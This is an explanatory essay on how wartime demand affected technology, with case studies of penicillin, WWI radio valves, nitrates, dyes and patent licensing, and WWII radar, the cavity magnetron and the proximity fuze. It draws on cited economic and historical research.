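# How wartime demand has affected the development of electronics, computing and materials

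## What wartime demand is and how it can speed technology up

Wartime demand means the purchases and research contracts that exist because of a war, a threatened war or a comparable emergency. Governments at war buy on a scale and at a speed that civilian markets rarely match, and historians and economists have argued for more than a century about how this affects technology. Some credit war with new inventions, while others think it mostly expands production of things already invented in peacetime and displaces a great deal of civilian work. The debate matters in practice because policymakers regularly cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for speeding up other technologies, including clean energy and artificial intelligence.

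The Second World War took penicillin from the laboratory to mass production, whereas the nuclear reactor was first built during the war. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and by the start of the war an Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain could purify the active molecule, but nobody could make it in quantity. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that after American firms took up the problem with government help, monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that was enough to treat some 650,000 people a month, up from about 400. Chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus in 1938, but the first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942, paid for with war money.

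### Four stages, each with its own date

War can move the date of each stage in a technology's development by a different amount, so a single date of "arrival" is not much use. Vannevar Bush ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency responsible for most civilian-led war research. He divided the path from laboratory to battlefield into nearly a dozen steps, from primary research through trial production to training users. Four stages are enough to follow a technology into civilian life: the idea, a working prototype, mass production and civilian use.

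The idea for the nuclear reactor came before the war and owed nothing to it, but war money brought the prototype forward. Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) dates commercial-scale nuclear power in the United States to 1962, twenty years after the Chicago prototype. For penicillin, the war mainly sped up mass production. The malaria drug chloroquine came out of an OSRD programme that tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but it arrived too late to be of use in the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug already on sale in the 1930s. Chloroquine then transformed the treatment of malaria in peacetime, so a war programme can produce a technology too late for the war and still bring forward its civilian use.

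Wartime demand can be expected to speed up the original idea behind a technology less than the later stages of its development. The historian John Nef argued in 1950 that wartime bursts of technical change draw on knowledge built up beforehand. He was answering Werner Sombart, who in 1913 had credited war with creating the economic institutions of capitalism. The leaders of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) worked much as Nef described, applying existing science because they had no time for exploratory work. The economist Vernon Ruttan at first shared Nef's view but later concluded that military buying had been a major source of commercial technology. The two positions are largely compatible, since Nef was writing about where the knowledge came from and Ruttan mainly about who paid to turn it into products.

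### How war speeds technology up

The most obvious way wartime demand speeds technology up is by increasing research funding. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in 1940–41, $142.5 million two years later, and more than $536 million in total. Gross and Sampat estimate that this was 10 to 100 times what the US government had been investing in science before. OSRD also funded projects quickly. Officials could review a project within a week, and researchers often began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. OSRD paid researchers to investigate a problem and write a final report, without requiring a particular device, so they were free to change their approach.

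Funding, and in many cases patriotism, drew scientists into war research. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, the work of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. A civilian employer probably could not have drawn in so many. Civilian physics and chemistry, meanwhile, could lose the work these scientists would otherwise have done.

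Guaranteed orders affect a later stage, the decision to build a factory. A firm that fears it will not sell enough to recover its investment will wait, and a government at war removes much of that fear. It also stops bargaining over price. In 1940 American officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) notes that by March 1942 only three criteria remained, and price was not among them: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. "The criterion is not low costs but victory," a War Department review board wrote in 1943. For new products whose cost nobody knew, the government reimbursed the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee. Such contracts gave manufacturers little reason to economise, though the hope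 of further orders gave them some.

Large wartime orders can force factories to change how they work. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. The industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) finds that rising demand made aircraft plants more productive, especially those already running close to their limits. Managers at those plants had the most to gain from subcontracting some work, keeping absenteeism down and replacing near-handmade methods with production lines.

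War also leads firms to share knowledge they would normally keep to themselves. To spread information, OSRD gave some companies trying to synthesise penicillin contracts that carried no funding. The firms had to send monthly progress reports, which officials could pass to the other contractors, and had to license any resulting patents to those contractors at reasonable royalties. Officials also helped competitors obtain antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. However, several companies refused OSRD's original patent terms, which left all rights to the government's discretion. Most industrial contractors ended up with first claim to their own patents, while the government received a royalty-free licence for military use.

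Finally, a government at war will pay for failure and duplication. In May 1942 the atomic programme had five competing ways of making bomb material, three for separating uranium and two for producing plutonium. Its leaders proposed pilot plants for all five before they knew which would work. They abandoned the centrifuge by the spring of 1943 and the heavy-water method soon after. They accepted spending that would look wasteful by commercial standards because they believed Germany might build a bomb first, and a few months' delay seemed worse to them than any amount of waste. Parallel efforts can also hinder each other. The effort to synthesise penicillin failed, and while it lasted it reportedly made firms slower to build plants for the natural product, because successful synthesis would have made those plants worthless.

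### Learning through production: Wright's law

One more channel has a formula attached. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that the cost of an aircraft fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. In its basic form the relationship, now known as Wright's law or the experience curve, is

c = c0 · Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), c0 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by about 20%. A product whose first unit costs $100 will cost $80 at the second unit, $64 at the fourth, $51 at the eighth and, after ten doublings, $11 at about the thousandth.

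If Wright's law holds, a surge of military buying lowers costs most for young technologies, because the fall in cost depends on how many times cumulative production doubles. Suppose the military orders 31,000 units of a product of which only 1,000 have been made. Cumulative production doubles five times, and with b at 0.32 the cost per unit falls by two thirds. The same order for a product of which a million have already been made would lower its unit cost by about 1%.

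Defence analysts still routinely use the relationship between unit cost and cumulative output (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025). Wright's version concerned the average cost of all units built so far, but over long runs average and unit cost fall by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the idea had figured in military procurement for at least a decade before Wright's paper, and Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve.

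In an ordinary market, a cheaper product sells more, so falling costs can raise cumulative production even if workers have learned nothing from making more. Ilzetzki finds a similar problem among wartime aircraft plants, because officials steered orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. But total orders depended largely on events at the front rather than on the price of bombers. Wartime data can therefore help economists separate the effect of production from improvement that comes with time, which fuller versions of the formula include as an added term.

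### How war slows technology down

The economist John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *War and Technological Progress* (2015), objects that the usual case for war as a stimulus ignores opportunity cost, because the people and materials would otherwise have been used for something else. Economists call the resulting loss of civilian work crowding out. Khan (2015), in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, finds crowding out in the American Civil War, which drew inventors with good alternatives into military technology while the financial returns to invention fell. Civilian work caught up quickly after the war, so it seems to have been delayed rather than permanently lost.

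The Second World War seems to have done less for US manufacturing productivity than its reputation suggests. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 1.4% a year over that period. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field blames sudden and temporary changes in what factories made, and argues that most of the learning applied only to particular military products. This finding and Ilzetzki's, that aircraft plants became more and more productive, can both be true. A plant that builds one bomber for three years gets better at it, but a car maker that switches to bombers and then back to cars is disrupted twice, and much of what its workers learned in between is of no further use.

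Secrecy makes it harder for others to build on an invention. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the more than 11,000 American patent applications that the Patent Office ordered secret during the war, roughly one in every 25 filed. Disclosure could bring two years in prison. Among firms outside the war research effort, later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for long periods, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on work. The orders did apparently achieve their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

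Destruction hardly features in the American record, so generalising from it requires care. Florey took penicillin to the United States in 1941 because the Oxford team could not get drug companies in war-torn Britain to help make enough even for human trials. The effect of broken trade is more ambiguous, because losing a supplier does immediate harm but may hasten a replacement that arrives years later. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all American supplies of quinine, then the standard malaria treatment. American researchers had already looked for substitutes in the 1930s, with little money or organisation, and OSRD had begun to support the search in 1941. The loss of Java made the work that eventually yielded chloroquine more urgent, but did not start it. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War had earlier helped to push German chemists towards atabrine, another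 substitute.

War can also leave civilians with technology designed for military needs. Nintil's *Was World War II Good for Growth* suggests that nuclear power's military origins may have favoured reactors suited to submarines over designs better suited to large power stations, and that slower development with more attention to safety and cost might have led to wider adoption. This is conjecture, but it illustrates how a technology that reaches civilians sooner may also serve them less well.

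### The date nobody observes

Saying that war brought a technology forward means comparing the date it arrived with the date it would have arrived without the war, and only the first is on record. According to IEEE-USA InSight, historians can only speculate about what the same research effort would have achieved in commercial hands. Gross and Sampat concede that without a counterfactual they cannot say for certain which features of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were essential, and that they depend heavily on participants' accounts.

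Some scholars have guessed how much later computers would have arrived without the war. Ruttan wrote a short history of computing in a world without the Second World War or the Cold War, in which the first commercial electronic computer appears in 1960. In Ruttan's chronology of real events, IBM put one on the market in 1952, which implies a delay of eight years. The historian Paul Edwards thought the delay would have been at least a decade. In the main text, Ruttan says computers would have come even more slowly than Edwards suggested, which is hard to reconcile with the eight years in the appendix. Ruttan acknowledges that the invented dates are "clearly subjective". Calculating the delay from the surge in wartime demand also requires an assumption about how production would have grown in peacetime.

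The choice of cases also introduces bias. Econlib's *And also versus Julian Simon and Alex Field* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who cites nuclear power, the computer, modern aircraft, the Internet and Silicon Valley to support the case for war. These are all successes. Nobody can list the civilian inventions that never appeared because their would-be inventors were working on radar, and few people remember the military projects that failed.

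How far back a study traces research also affects how important military need appears. In the 1960s, a Pentagon study called HINDSIGHT traced the research behind twenty major weapons systems back about twenty years and concluded that military need had motivated most of it. Two rival studies, one of them called TRACES, went further back and found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered much more. HINDSIGHT was always likely to find military funding because it started from weapons that worked and went back only two decades.

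Ruttan's six case studies are likewise all of technologies that succeeded, but the book does mention a programme that had not. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence effort of the 1980s, used several times the resources of the Manhattan Project. Some two decades later, Ruttan could identify no credible prospect of a major commercial spin-off, though he allowed that two decades might be too short a wait. Choosing cases from what a government bought, rather than from what later became famous, partly corrects for this selection. Lafond and colleagues did this with more than 500 military products, most of them long forgotten. Their data can be used to estimate how far production lowered costs, but not to answer the harder question of when something like the reactor would have first worked in a world at peace.

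## Radio valves, nitrates, dyes and optical glass in the First World War

Werner Sombart argued in *Krieg und Kapitalismus* (1913) that war helped build capitalism. He allowed that it destroyed wealth in the short run, according to the summary in Providence's *Can the Military Boost Economic Growth* (2025), but saw long-run gains from demand and scarcity. *From Historicizing to the Obsolescence of War* explains that Sombart thought war greatly increased demand, and that growth depended on demand. On scarcity, Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra (2026) draw attention to his account of deforestation, which pushed industry from wood to coal.

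In his reply, *War and human progress* (1950), Nef argued that war had mostly hindered industry. He also reported an American engineer's opinion that war allows little technical progress except a forced, "hothouse" kind. The First World War is a fair test of both views, because radio valves, synthetic nitrates, dyes and optical glass all existed in 1914 but were at different stages of development.

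### The radio valve

A radio valve, or vacuum tube, is a glass bulb with the air pumped out and metal parts inside. In a triode, which has three such parts, an electric current heats a filament until it gives off electrons, which a positively charged plate attracts. A wire grid sits between the filament and the plate. A small change in the grid's voltage alters the current through the valve as much as a far larger change in the plate's voltage would. In the standard French wartime valve, one volt on the grid had about the same effect as ten on the plate. A triode could therefore amplify a faint signal. It could also detect radio waves, generate them, and make them carry speech.

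Valve amplifiers were already in use before the war. Lee de Forest had added the grid to John Fleming's two-electrode valve in the 1900s, and by 1912 American industrial researchers had shown that a better vacuum made the device far more useful. A telephone amplifier using Western Electric's valve went into service on 18 October 1913, according to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford. In Germany, Telefunken had settled on high-vacuum valves for radio reception by early 1914 (Tyne 1946, *Saga of the Vacuum Tube*) and produced its first amplifier using them that July.

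France started further behind. Days after the war began, the engineer Paul Pichon returned from the United States with a few of de Forest's valves and gave them to Colonel Gustave Ferrié, who ran French military telegraphy. *About the French TM-Valve, the Forerunner of the R-Valve* (BVWS Bulletin, 2003) describes how the French improved on them. The samples had a poor vacuum and performed badly, so Ferrié sent the physicist Henri Abraham to a light-bulb factory in Lyon to improve them. A straight copy proved too delicate, and a version of General Electric's design worked very well but cost too much. Abraham's fourth design, a filament inside a spiral grid inside a cylindrical plate, went into production in February 1915. Many of these valves arrived broken. When Ferrié complained, two colleagues in Lyon turned the electrodes on their side and had a sturdier model within 48 hours.

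The army wanted a single valve for every purpose because one type was easier to supply and distribute. Tyne put the output of the two French factories at "more than 100,000", but one historian of the valve, working from the surviving documents, arrived at about 1.1 million by the end of the war. Output in 1918 reached 1,000 a day. To make 1.1 million, the factories would have had to average about 800 a day from February 1915 onwards, which seems too high if 1,000 was the peak for both together. Several hundred thousand looks more plausible. Britain copied the design as its R valve, for which the UQ Physics Museum gives a wartime total of 100,000. A San Francisco firm also supplied R valves to the British government, following a written specification that set details such as the thickness of the nickel plate and the number of turns in the grid (*R Type Specification*).

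American production grew later and faster. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, its factories made at most 300 or 400 valves a week. By 1919 they could make well over a million a year, at least a fifty-fold increase, according to the army's chief signal officer, Squier (1919), in *Annual Reports of the War Department*. In late 1917, after seeing six samples, the US Navy placed its first order with General Electric, for 1,000 receiving valves (Vacuum Tube Archive's *From Research Lab to the Field*, 2023). Western Electric alone made around half a million of the two main army types, according to *VT-1*, a collector's catalogue entry.

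The hard part was making valves uniform enough that a soldier could replace one in the field without readjusting the whole set. De Forest's company had been testing and grading its valves one by one. Factories now had to hold the gap between filament and grid to a small fraction of an inch, and drive gas out of the metal parts by baking the valves in electric ovens while running excessive power through them. Army engineers wrote the performance tests and placed inspectors and equipment in the factories so that valves from different makers would be interchangeable.

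Squier believed that this work had achieved in under two years what would have taken "at least a decade" in peacetime, but his own organisation had directed it and the report gives no calculation. The estimate is more plausible for manufacturing than for the valve itself, since telephone companies and Telefunken were already improving valves before armies asked them to. Mass production did not make every kind of valve cheap. In January 1920 the US Navy calculated that a low-power valve transmitter cost $1,000 a year to maintain, compared with $100 for the older arc type, largely because of the price of transmitting valves.

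### Suspending the patent war

American firms also faced a patent obstacle that only the government could remove. In September 1916 a court found that de Forest's triode infringed the Fleming patent, owned by the American Marconi company, and that Marconi had infringed de Forest's patent on the grid. Howeth (1963) explains in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that neither could legally make a triode without the other's consent, and no one else could make one without the consent of both.

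Military suppliers kept producing, relying on a ruling that patent owners could claim damages only from the government. In March 1918 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling, and the manufacturers threatened to stop production. Within weeks Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, wrote to de Forest's company accepting certain responsibilities for patent claims. In July, Congress passed a law that limited patent owners to suing the United States for reasonable compensation. A manufacturer working for the government could now combine everyone's inventions in one radio set, although the companies had not agreed to pool their patents.

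A government board later examined about $40.4 million of radio equipment, most of it bought since 1916, and recommended paying patent owners a moderate $2.87 million, or about 7% of the purchase price. Seven firms had asked for a total of $14.86 million.

The protection covered only government work, so the deadlock over patents returned after the war, even though the inventions had worked well together during it. Edwin Armstrong, one of the inventors, testified that nobody could build a workable set "without using practically all the inventions which were then known". In January 1920 the navy appealed to the main patent holders to reach an agreement, arguing that ships without valves could not communicate properly in distress. General Electric and the telephone company AT&T signed a cross-licence that July. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which General Electric had helped to set up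 in 1919, sold the resulting valves but for two years refused to supply them to its competitors in merchant shipping. Howeth judges that the large manufacturers' patent policy slowed radio for more than five years.

### Nitrates

Explosives and fertilisers both need nitrogen in a chemically reactive form, and before 1914 Germany imported much of it as nitrate mined in Chile. The Allied blockade ended those shipments, but German chemists already had an alternative. Fritz Haber had used high pressure and a catalyst to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen from the air, and Carl Bosch's engineers at the chemical company BASF had turned the reaction into an industrial process. BASF's first ammonia plant, at Oppau, began production in September 1913 and was intended to supply farmers.

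The war therefore came too late to affect the invention or the first factory, but it changed what BASF made and how much. Munitions makers needed nitric acid, so BASF had to convert ammonia in large quantities, using a reaction chemists already knew. With state support, it also built a much larger ammonia plant at Leuna, which opened in 1917. Farmers would probably have bought the output of a second plant eventually, but any estimate of how many years the war saved is a guess.

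Other countries could not easily copy BASF's process. The company's patents described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but left out the particulars of the catalyst. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process, as Moser and Voena (2012) note in *Compulsory Licensing*.

### Glass and dyes under blockade

Optical glass and dyes were established German products. Germany's enemies suddenly had to make their own, as the United States later had to do with rubber. Britain had bought most of the glass for its binoculars, rangefinders and gunsights from Germany, mainly from the Schott works at Jena. Chance Brothers of Birmingham expanded to replace this supply, and in the United States the lens maker Bausch & Lomb worked with government-backed scientists on the same problem. Schott already sold such glass, so the war spread the technology to new countries but did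 not cause it to be invented sooner.

In 1914 the United States imported 90% of its indigo from Germany, and the last shipment of German dyes arrived in March 1915. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917, as the navy's need for blue uniforms grew. Despite the high prices, by late 1919 American companies had learned to make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war, and Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. Another firm acquired the American machinery and patents of the German company Bayer but could not work out how to make Bayer's 63 drugs.

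Moser and Voena studied the effect of also letting American firms use German patents. The US government confiscated all enemy-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 and its later amendments, and American firms took licences on 727 of the chemical patents between 1919 and 1926. Moser and Voena sorted nearly 129,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow subclasses, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. They asked whether patenting by American inventors rose more after 1918 in those 336 subclasses than in the rest. Tariffs and better scientific training affected all the subclasses, so the comparison largely removes their effects.

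American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass, compared with an average of 0.62. Moser and Voena estimate the overall effect at about 20%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase. But when Moser and Voena assigned each patent only to its primary subclass, the increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence still was. The estimates may also be too low, because American firms tended to take licences where they had been weak and so had more catching up to do.

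The gains first became significant in 1927 and reached full strength only after 1931, which implies that applications surged from about 1929, when most firms had held their licences for six to nine years. The gains also came from confiscation rather than wartime demand. To separate the two effects, Moser and Voena looked only at indigo patents, assuming that the shortage had affected all of them alike, and found that licensing still had an effect.

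Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, found that invention rose by 30% among German firms whose confiscated patents Americans had licensed, although confiscation might have been expected to discourage them. An earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), compares 212 fields of chemistry. German inventors' patent applications rose from 10.77 a year up to 1918 to 16.49 afterwards in fields with licensing, and from 5.05 to 5.54 in the others. The increase was about 5.2 applications a year larger in the fields with licensing. Allowing for trends in patenting by foreigners reduces this difference to 2.97, or 28% of those fields' earlier level.

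Some of the new patents may have been defensive filings of little value, but the number that owners paid to renew for at least five years rose by 17%. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition, which suggests that new American rivals pushed German firms to invent more. In azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patenting instead fell after the war, when dye makers had far more capacity than they could use.

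### The cost of severed scientific exchange

The war forced some manufacturing knowledge across borders, but it stopped much of the normal international scientific exchange. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the interruption using the stamps that Harvard librarians put on journals as they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Only seven large international congresses were held from 1915 to 1918, compared with 443 from 1900 to 1914. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues that formally ended only in 1926.

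After 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from their own country. Citations of prewar enemy research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were apparently still willing to cite the other side but did not know about its recent work.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The first group also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and coined fewer of the new terms that later appeared in patents. The results hold without chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work. Because the study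 compares groups, it does not measure the total loss to science, and the boycott accounts for some of the damage. Patent secrecy later cut researchers off from one another's work in a similar way.

### Stage in 1914 and size of effect

Nef was right about where the ideas came from, since all four technologies predated the war. The effect of demand that Sombart described is clearest in the triode, the only one of the four products that was both new and wanted in enormous numbers. Scarcity took effect more slowly than Sombart's theory might suggest, and in dyes it was not enough without confiscated patents and a decade of practice.

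| Case | Stage in 1914 | What the war changed | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triode | Working product, made in small numbers | Standardisation and mass production | US output up at least fifty-fold; Squier claimed a decade's gain |
| Synthetic ammonia | One commercial plant, in Germany | Larger scale and conversion to nitric acid | No gain for the invention; years saved in expansion unknown |
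| Optical glass | Established in Germany | New production in Britain and the United States | Years gained unknown |
| Dyes | Established in Germany, weak in the United States | Shortage, then licensed German patents | About 20% more US patents in licensed subclasses, mostly in the 1930s (Moser and Voena) |
| Basic science | Open international exchange | Loss of access to enemy research | About 30% lower output for US biochemists relative to biologists (Iaria and colleagues) |

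## Radar, the proximity fuze and the organisation of wartime research, 1939–1945

In 1939 radar was roughly where the triode had been in 1914: several countries had working sets, but none had made many. A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes from ships and aircraft. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay between pulse and echo gives the distance:

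distance = speed of light × delay / 2

An echo that arrives a ten-thousandth of a second after the pulse has come from an object 15 km away.

According to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, a radar echo may be only a millionth of a billionth as strong as the pulse, and the receiver, which is close to a powerful transmitter, has to detect it. Robert Page of the US Naval Research Laboratory obtained pulse echoes from an aircraft in December 1934. However, the pulse and echo ran together on the screen, according to Allison's *New Eye for the Navy* (1981). Page spent the next year designing a receiver that shut down during each pulse and recovered in time for the echo.

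### Radar before the war

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships by reflected radio waves. Shipping companies were impressed but did not buy it, since capital was scarce and their ships could already communicate by wireless. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) describes how fear of bombers led Britain to fund radar thirty years later. In February 1935 a British test showed that an aircraft about 13 km away reflected a measurable amount of a radio beam. The test did not locate the aircraft, but the official in charge of air force research immediately provided £12,300. By September 1939 Britain had 18 early-warning stations, known as Chain Home, and had placed radar contracts worth £10 million. This was wartime demand even though Britain was still at peace, because the threat of German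 bombing prompted the spending.

The United States had similar knowledge but felt less threatened. Its Naval Research Laboratory had five people working on radar in April 1939 and 18 in September 1940, when Britain had about 500 development engineers working on it. The threat of war had led Britain to build many more sets, and more kinds of set, but not better ones. An American set tested at sea in January 1939 detected aircraft 77 km away, and Allison judges that most of the equipment the US Navy had on order in 1940 was at least as good as what the British were using.

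Germany had the most advanced radar sets in 1939, and even Japan had detected ships at 5 km. Four countries were working on radar by the early 1930s, so it would almost certainly have arrived without the Second World War. It is harder to say whether it would have come so soon without the fear of war. There was some civilian interest, as the American company RCA was demonstrating a low-power collision-warning system in 1934.

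### The cavity magnetron

The long wavelength of the prewar sets was a serious limitation. A narrow beam gives a more accurate direction and separates targets that are close together. The width of a beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a shorter wavelength allows a smaller antenna for the same beam width. The antenna widths below are calculated from this rule for a beam of about 8 degrees.

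| Equipment | Wavelength | Antenna width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain Home (Britain) | 13 m | 93 m |
| CXAM (US Navy) | 1.5 m | 11 m |
| Würzburg (Germany) | 50 cm | 3.6 m |
| First cavity magnetron, 1940 | 10 cm | 70 cm |
| Later magnetron, 1941 | 3.3 cm | 24 cm |

Chain Home transmitted radio waves across a whole sector of sky rather than in a narrow beam. A night fighter needed a narrower beam. At a wavelength of 1.5 m, any antenna small enough for an aircraft produced such a broad beam that much of it hit the ground, and the ground echo hid everything further away than the aircraft's own height. A fighter flying at 3 km could not detect a bomber 4 km ahead. British calculations suggested that a wavelength of about 10 cm would solve the problem.

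The best prewar valves produced only a few tens of watts at a wavelength of 10 cm, too little for radar. In an ordinary valve, electrons take a short time to cross from filament to plate, and at very high frequencies the grid voltage reverses before they get there. A German navy researcher had tried 13.5 cm in 1933 and found the signal too weak, and American laboratories had the same difficulty.

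In September 1939 the British Admiralty began paying for a study of the problem at the University of Birmingham. Two physicists there, John Randall and Harry Boot, sketched a solution in a single afternoon that November. Both were new to the subject and knew little of the literature, which Allison thinks helped because they had to reason from first principles.

Randall and Boot's cavity magnetron was a copper block with a large central hole and a ring of smaller holes around it, each joined to the centre by a narrow slot. A heated electrode in the centre gave off electrons, and a high voltage drew them towards the copper. A magnet bent their paths so that they swept past the slots and set up electrical oscillations in the smaller holes, much as air blown across the top of a bottle produces a note. The size of the holes determined the wavelength. Randall and Boot first tried the device on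 21 February 1940, and within a day it was producing 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 cm.

The original idea predated the war, as General Electric had invented a simpler magnetron in 1921. The war provided the money for this attempt and a reason to want a wavelength of 10 cm in particular. Many laboratories were looking for a powerful microwave source, so someone would probably have found one in peacetime too, but any estimate of the delay would be a guess.

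### The Tizard mission

Britain had the magnetron but not enough factories, so Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, proposed sharing British secrets with the United States in the hope of using American industry. Robert Watson-Watt, the leading British radar engineer, objected that Britain would give away more than it gained. The government eventually offered its secrets without asking for anything specific in return, and Tizard's mission arrived in the late summer of 1940 with one of the first twelve production magnetrons. Bell Telephone Laboratories ran it on 6 October and was soon making copies.

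The mission also brought operating experience. On 4 October the Naval Research Laboratory compared the two countries' equipment and found the US Navy behind in every category of radar in actual use. It attributed this partly to the British willingness to install sets before perfecting them, whereas the US Navy was "reluctant to accept developments which are short of perfection". Watson-Watt had summed up the British approach in the motto "Give them the third best to go on with".

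Urgency can also delay new technology, as it did with microwave radar in Germany. In January 1939, short of technical staff and without a powerful microwave source, Germany officially abandoned centimetre waves in favour of longer ones. In early 1941 an engineer at Telefunken proposed a 20 cm radar for night fighters, but officials said there was no time to experiment and told the company to use its existing 50 cm technology. Germany began copying British microwave radar only after a bomber carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943, and had a prototype within six months. It had largely caught up by late 1944, but that was too late to make a difference.

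The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes much of Germany's failure to rivalry between its armed services and a lack of central direction. Both did harm, but the German air force centralised its radar development in May 1942 and still could not catch up. The lack of a magnetron may have mattered as much as poor organisation.

### The Radiation Laboratory

On the British visitors' advice, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which preceded OSRD and later became part of it, set up a central microwave laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It was called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* dates its founding to 24 October 1940 and puts its staff at 3,897 in August 1945. The American Institute of Physics likewise says it grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people.

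The laboratory's contracts were worth about $100 million. The usual figure, $106.8 million, is the total for the whole of MIT. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, compiled OSRD's contracts from the US National Archives and found that the laboratory accounted for 94% of that total. Its contracts averaged around $20 million a year, whereas all American universities together had spent some $30 million a year on research before the war, according to *Time*.

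Research was a small part of the cost of radar. The American military bought more than $3 billion worth of radar by 1945. MIT News credits the MIT Radiation Laboratory with designing almost half of the radar used in the war, and puts the value of its sets at $1.5 billion. Army orders for one model, a trailer-mounted set for aiming anti-aircraft guns, were worth more than the entire Boulder Dam project.

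The laboratory's researchers had planned to hand over rough working models for companies to manufacture, but production was harder than they had expected. Few firms had experience with microwaves, and those that did were busy with other war work. Companies therefore sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and draw up plans, then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and small trial orders to learn on. By 1943 much of the laboratory's effort had shifted from physics to engineering, production and deployment.

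### Silicon and germanium

Microwave receivers also needed a different component. A receiver converts the echo to a lower frequency before amplifying it, and the valves that normally did this were unusable above about 900 megahertz, while a 10 cm radar works at 3,000 megahertz. Engineers went back to a device from the early days of radio, the crystal detector, in which a fine wire touches a piece of silicon. Current flows through the contact much more easily in one direction than in the other, and the contact is small enough to respond to microwaves.

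Early radio listeners had moved the wire of a crystal detector by hand until they found a spot that worked. Radar crews could not do that, and they needed replacement detectors that behaved like the originals. Ordinary silicon contained varying traces of other elements, which changed how well it conducted, so researchers learned to purify it and then add a small, measured amount of a chosen impurity. The chemical company Du Pont made high-purity silicon for the detectors, while a group at Purdue University under Karl Lark-Horovitz did similar work on germanium, which could withstand higher voltages in the reverse direction.

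Detector makers had to turn an unreliable device into an interchangeable part, as valve makers had in 1917. This time the solution was purer silicon. Each detector used only a speck of it, so the military contributed more by insisting on purity than by the quantity it bought. Civilian radio had little use for such detectors in 1940, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for the work so soon. The purified materials, and people who knew how to handle them, were available when Bell Laboratories began the work that led to the transistor.

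### The proximity fuze

Quantity mattered a great deal for the proximity fuze, a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. Without it, gunners had to set a shell to explode after a fixed time, and a small error in estimating the target's distance wasted the shot. The fuze sends out a radio wave, and the wave that bounces back from an aircraft has a slightly different frequency because the shell and aircraft are moving relative to each other. Combining the two waves produces a signal that grows stronger as the shell approaches, and at a set strength the fuze detonates the charge.

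The proximity fuze worked on a fairly simple principle, but its components had to survive being fired from a gun, which accelerated them at up to about 20,000 times gravity and spun them rapidly. Ordinary glass valves would have shattered. Engineers started from the miniature valves used in hearing aids and strengthened the filaments and supports. An ordinary battery would have gone flat in storage, so they designed one that kept its liquid electrolyte in a glass capsule until the shock of firing broke the capsule.

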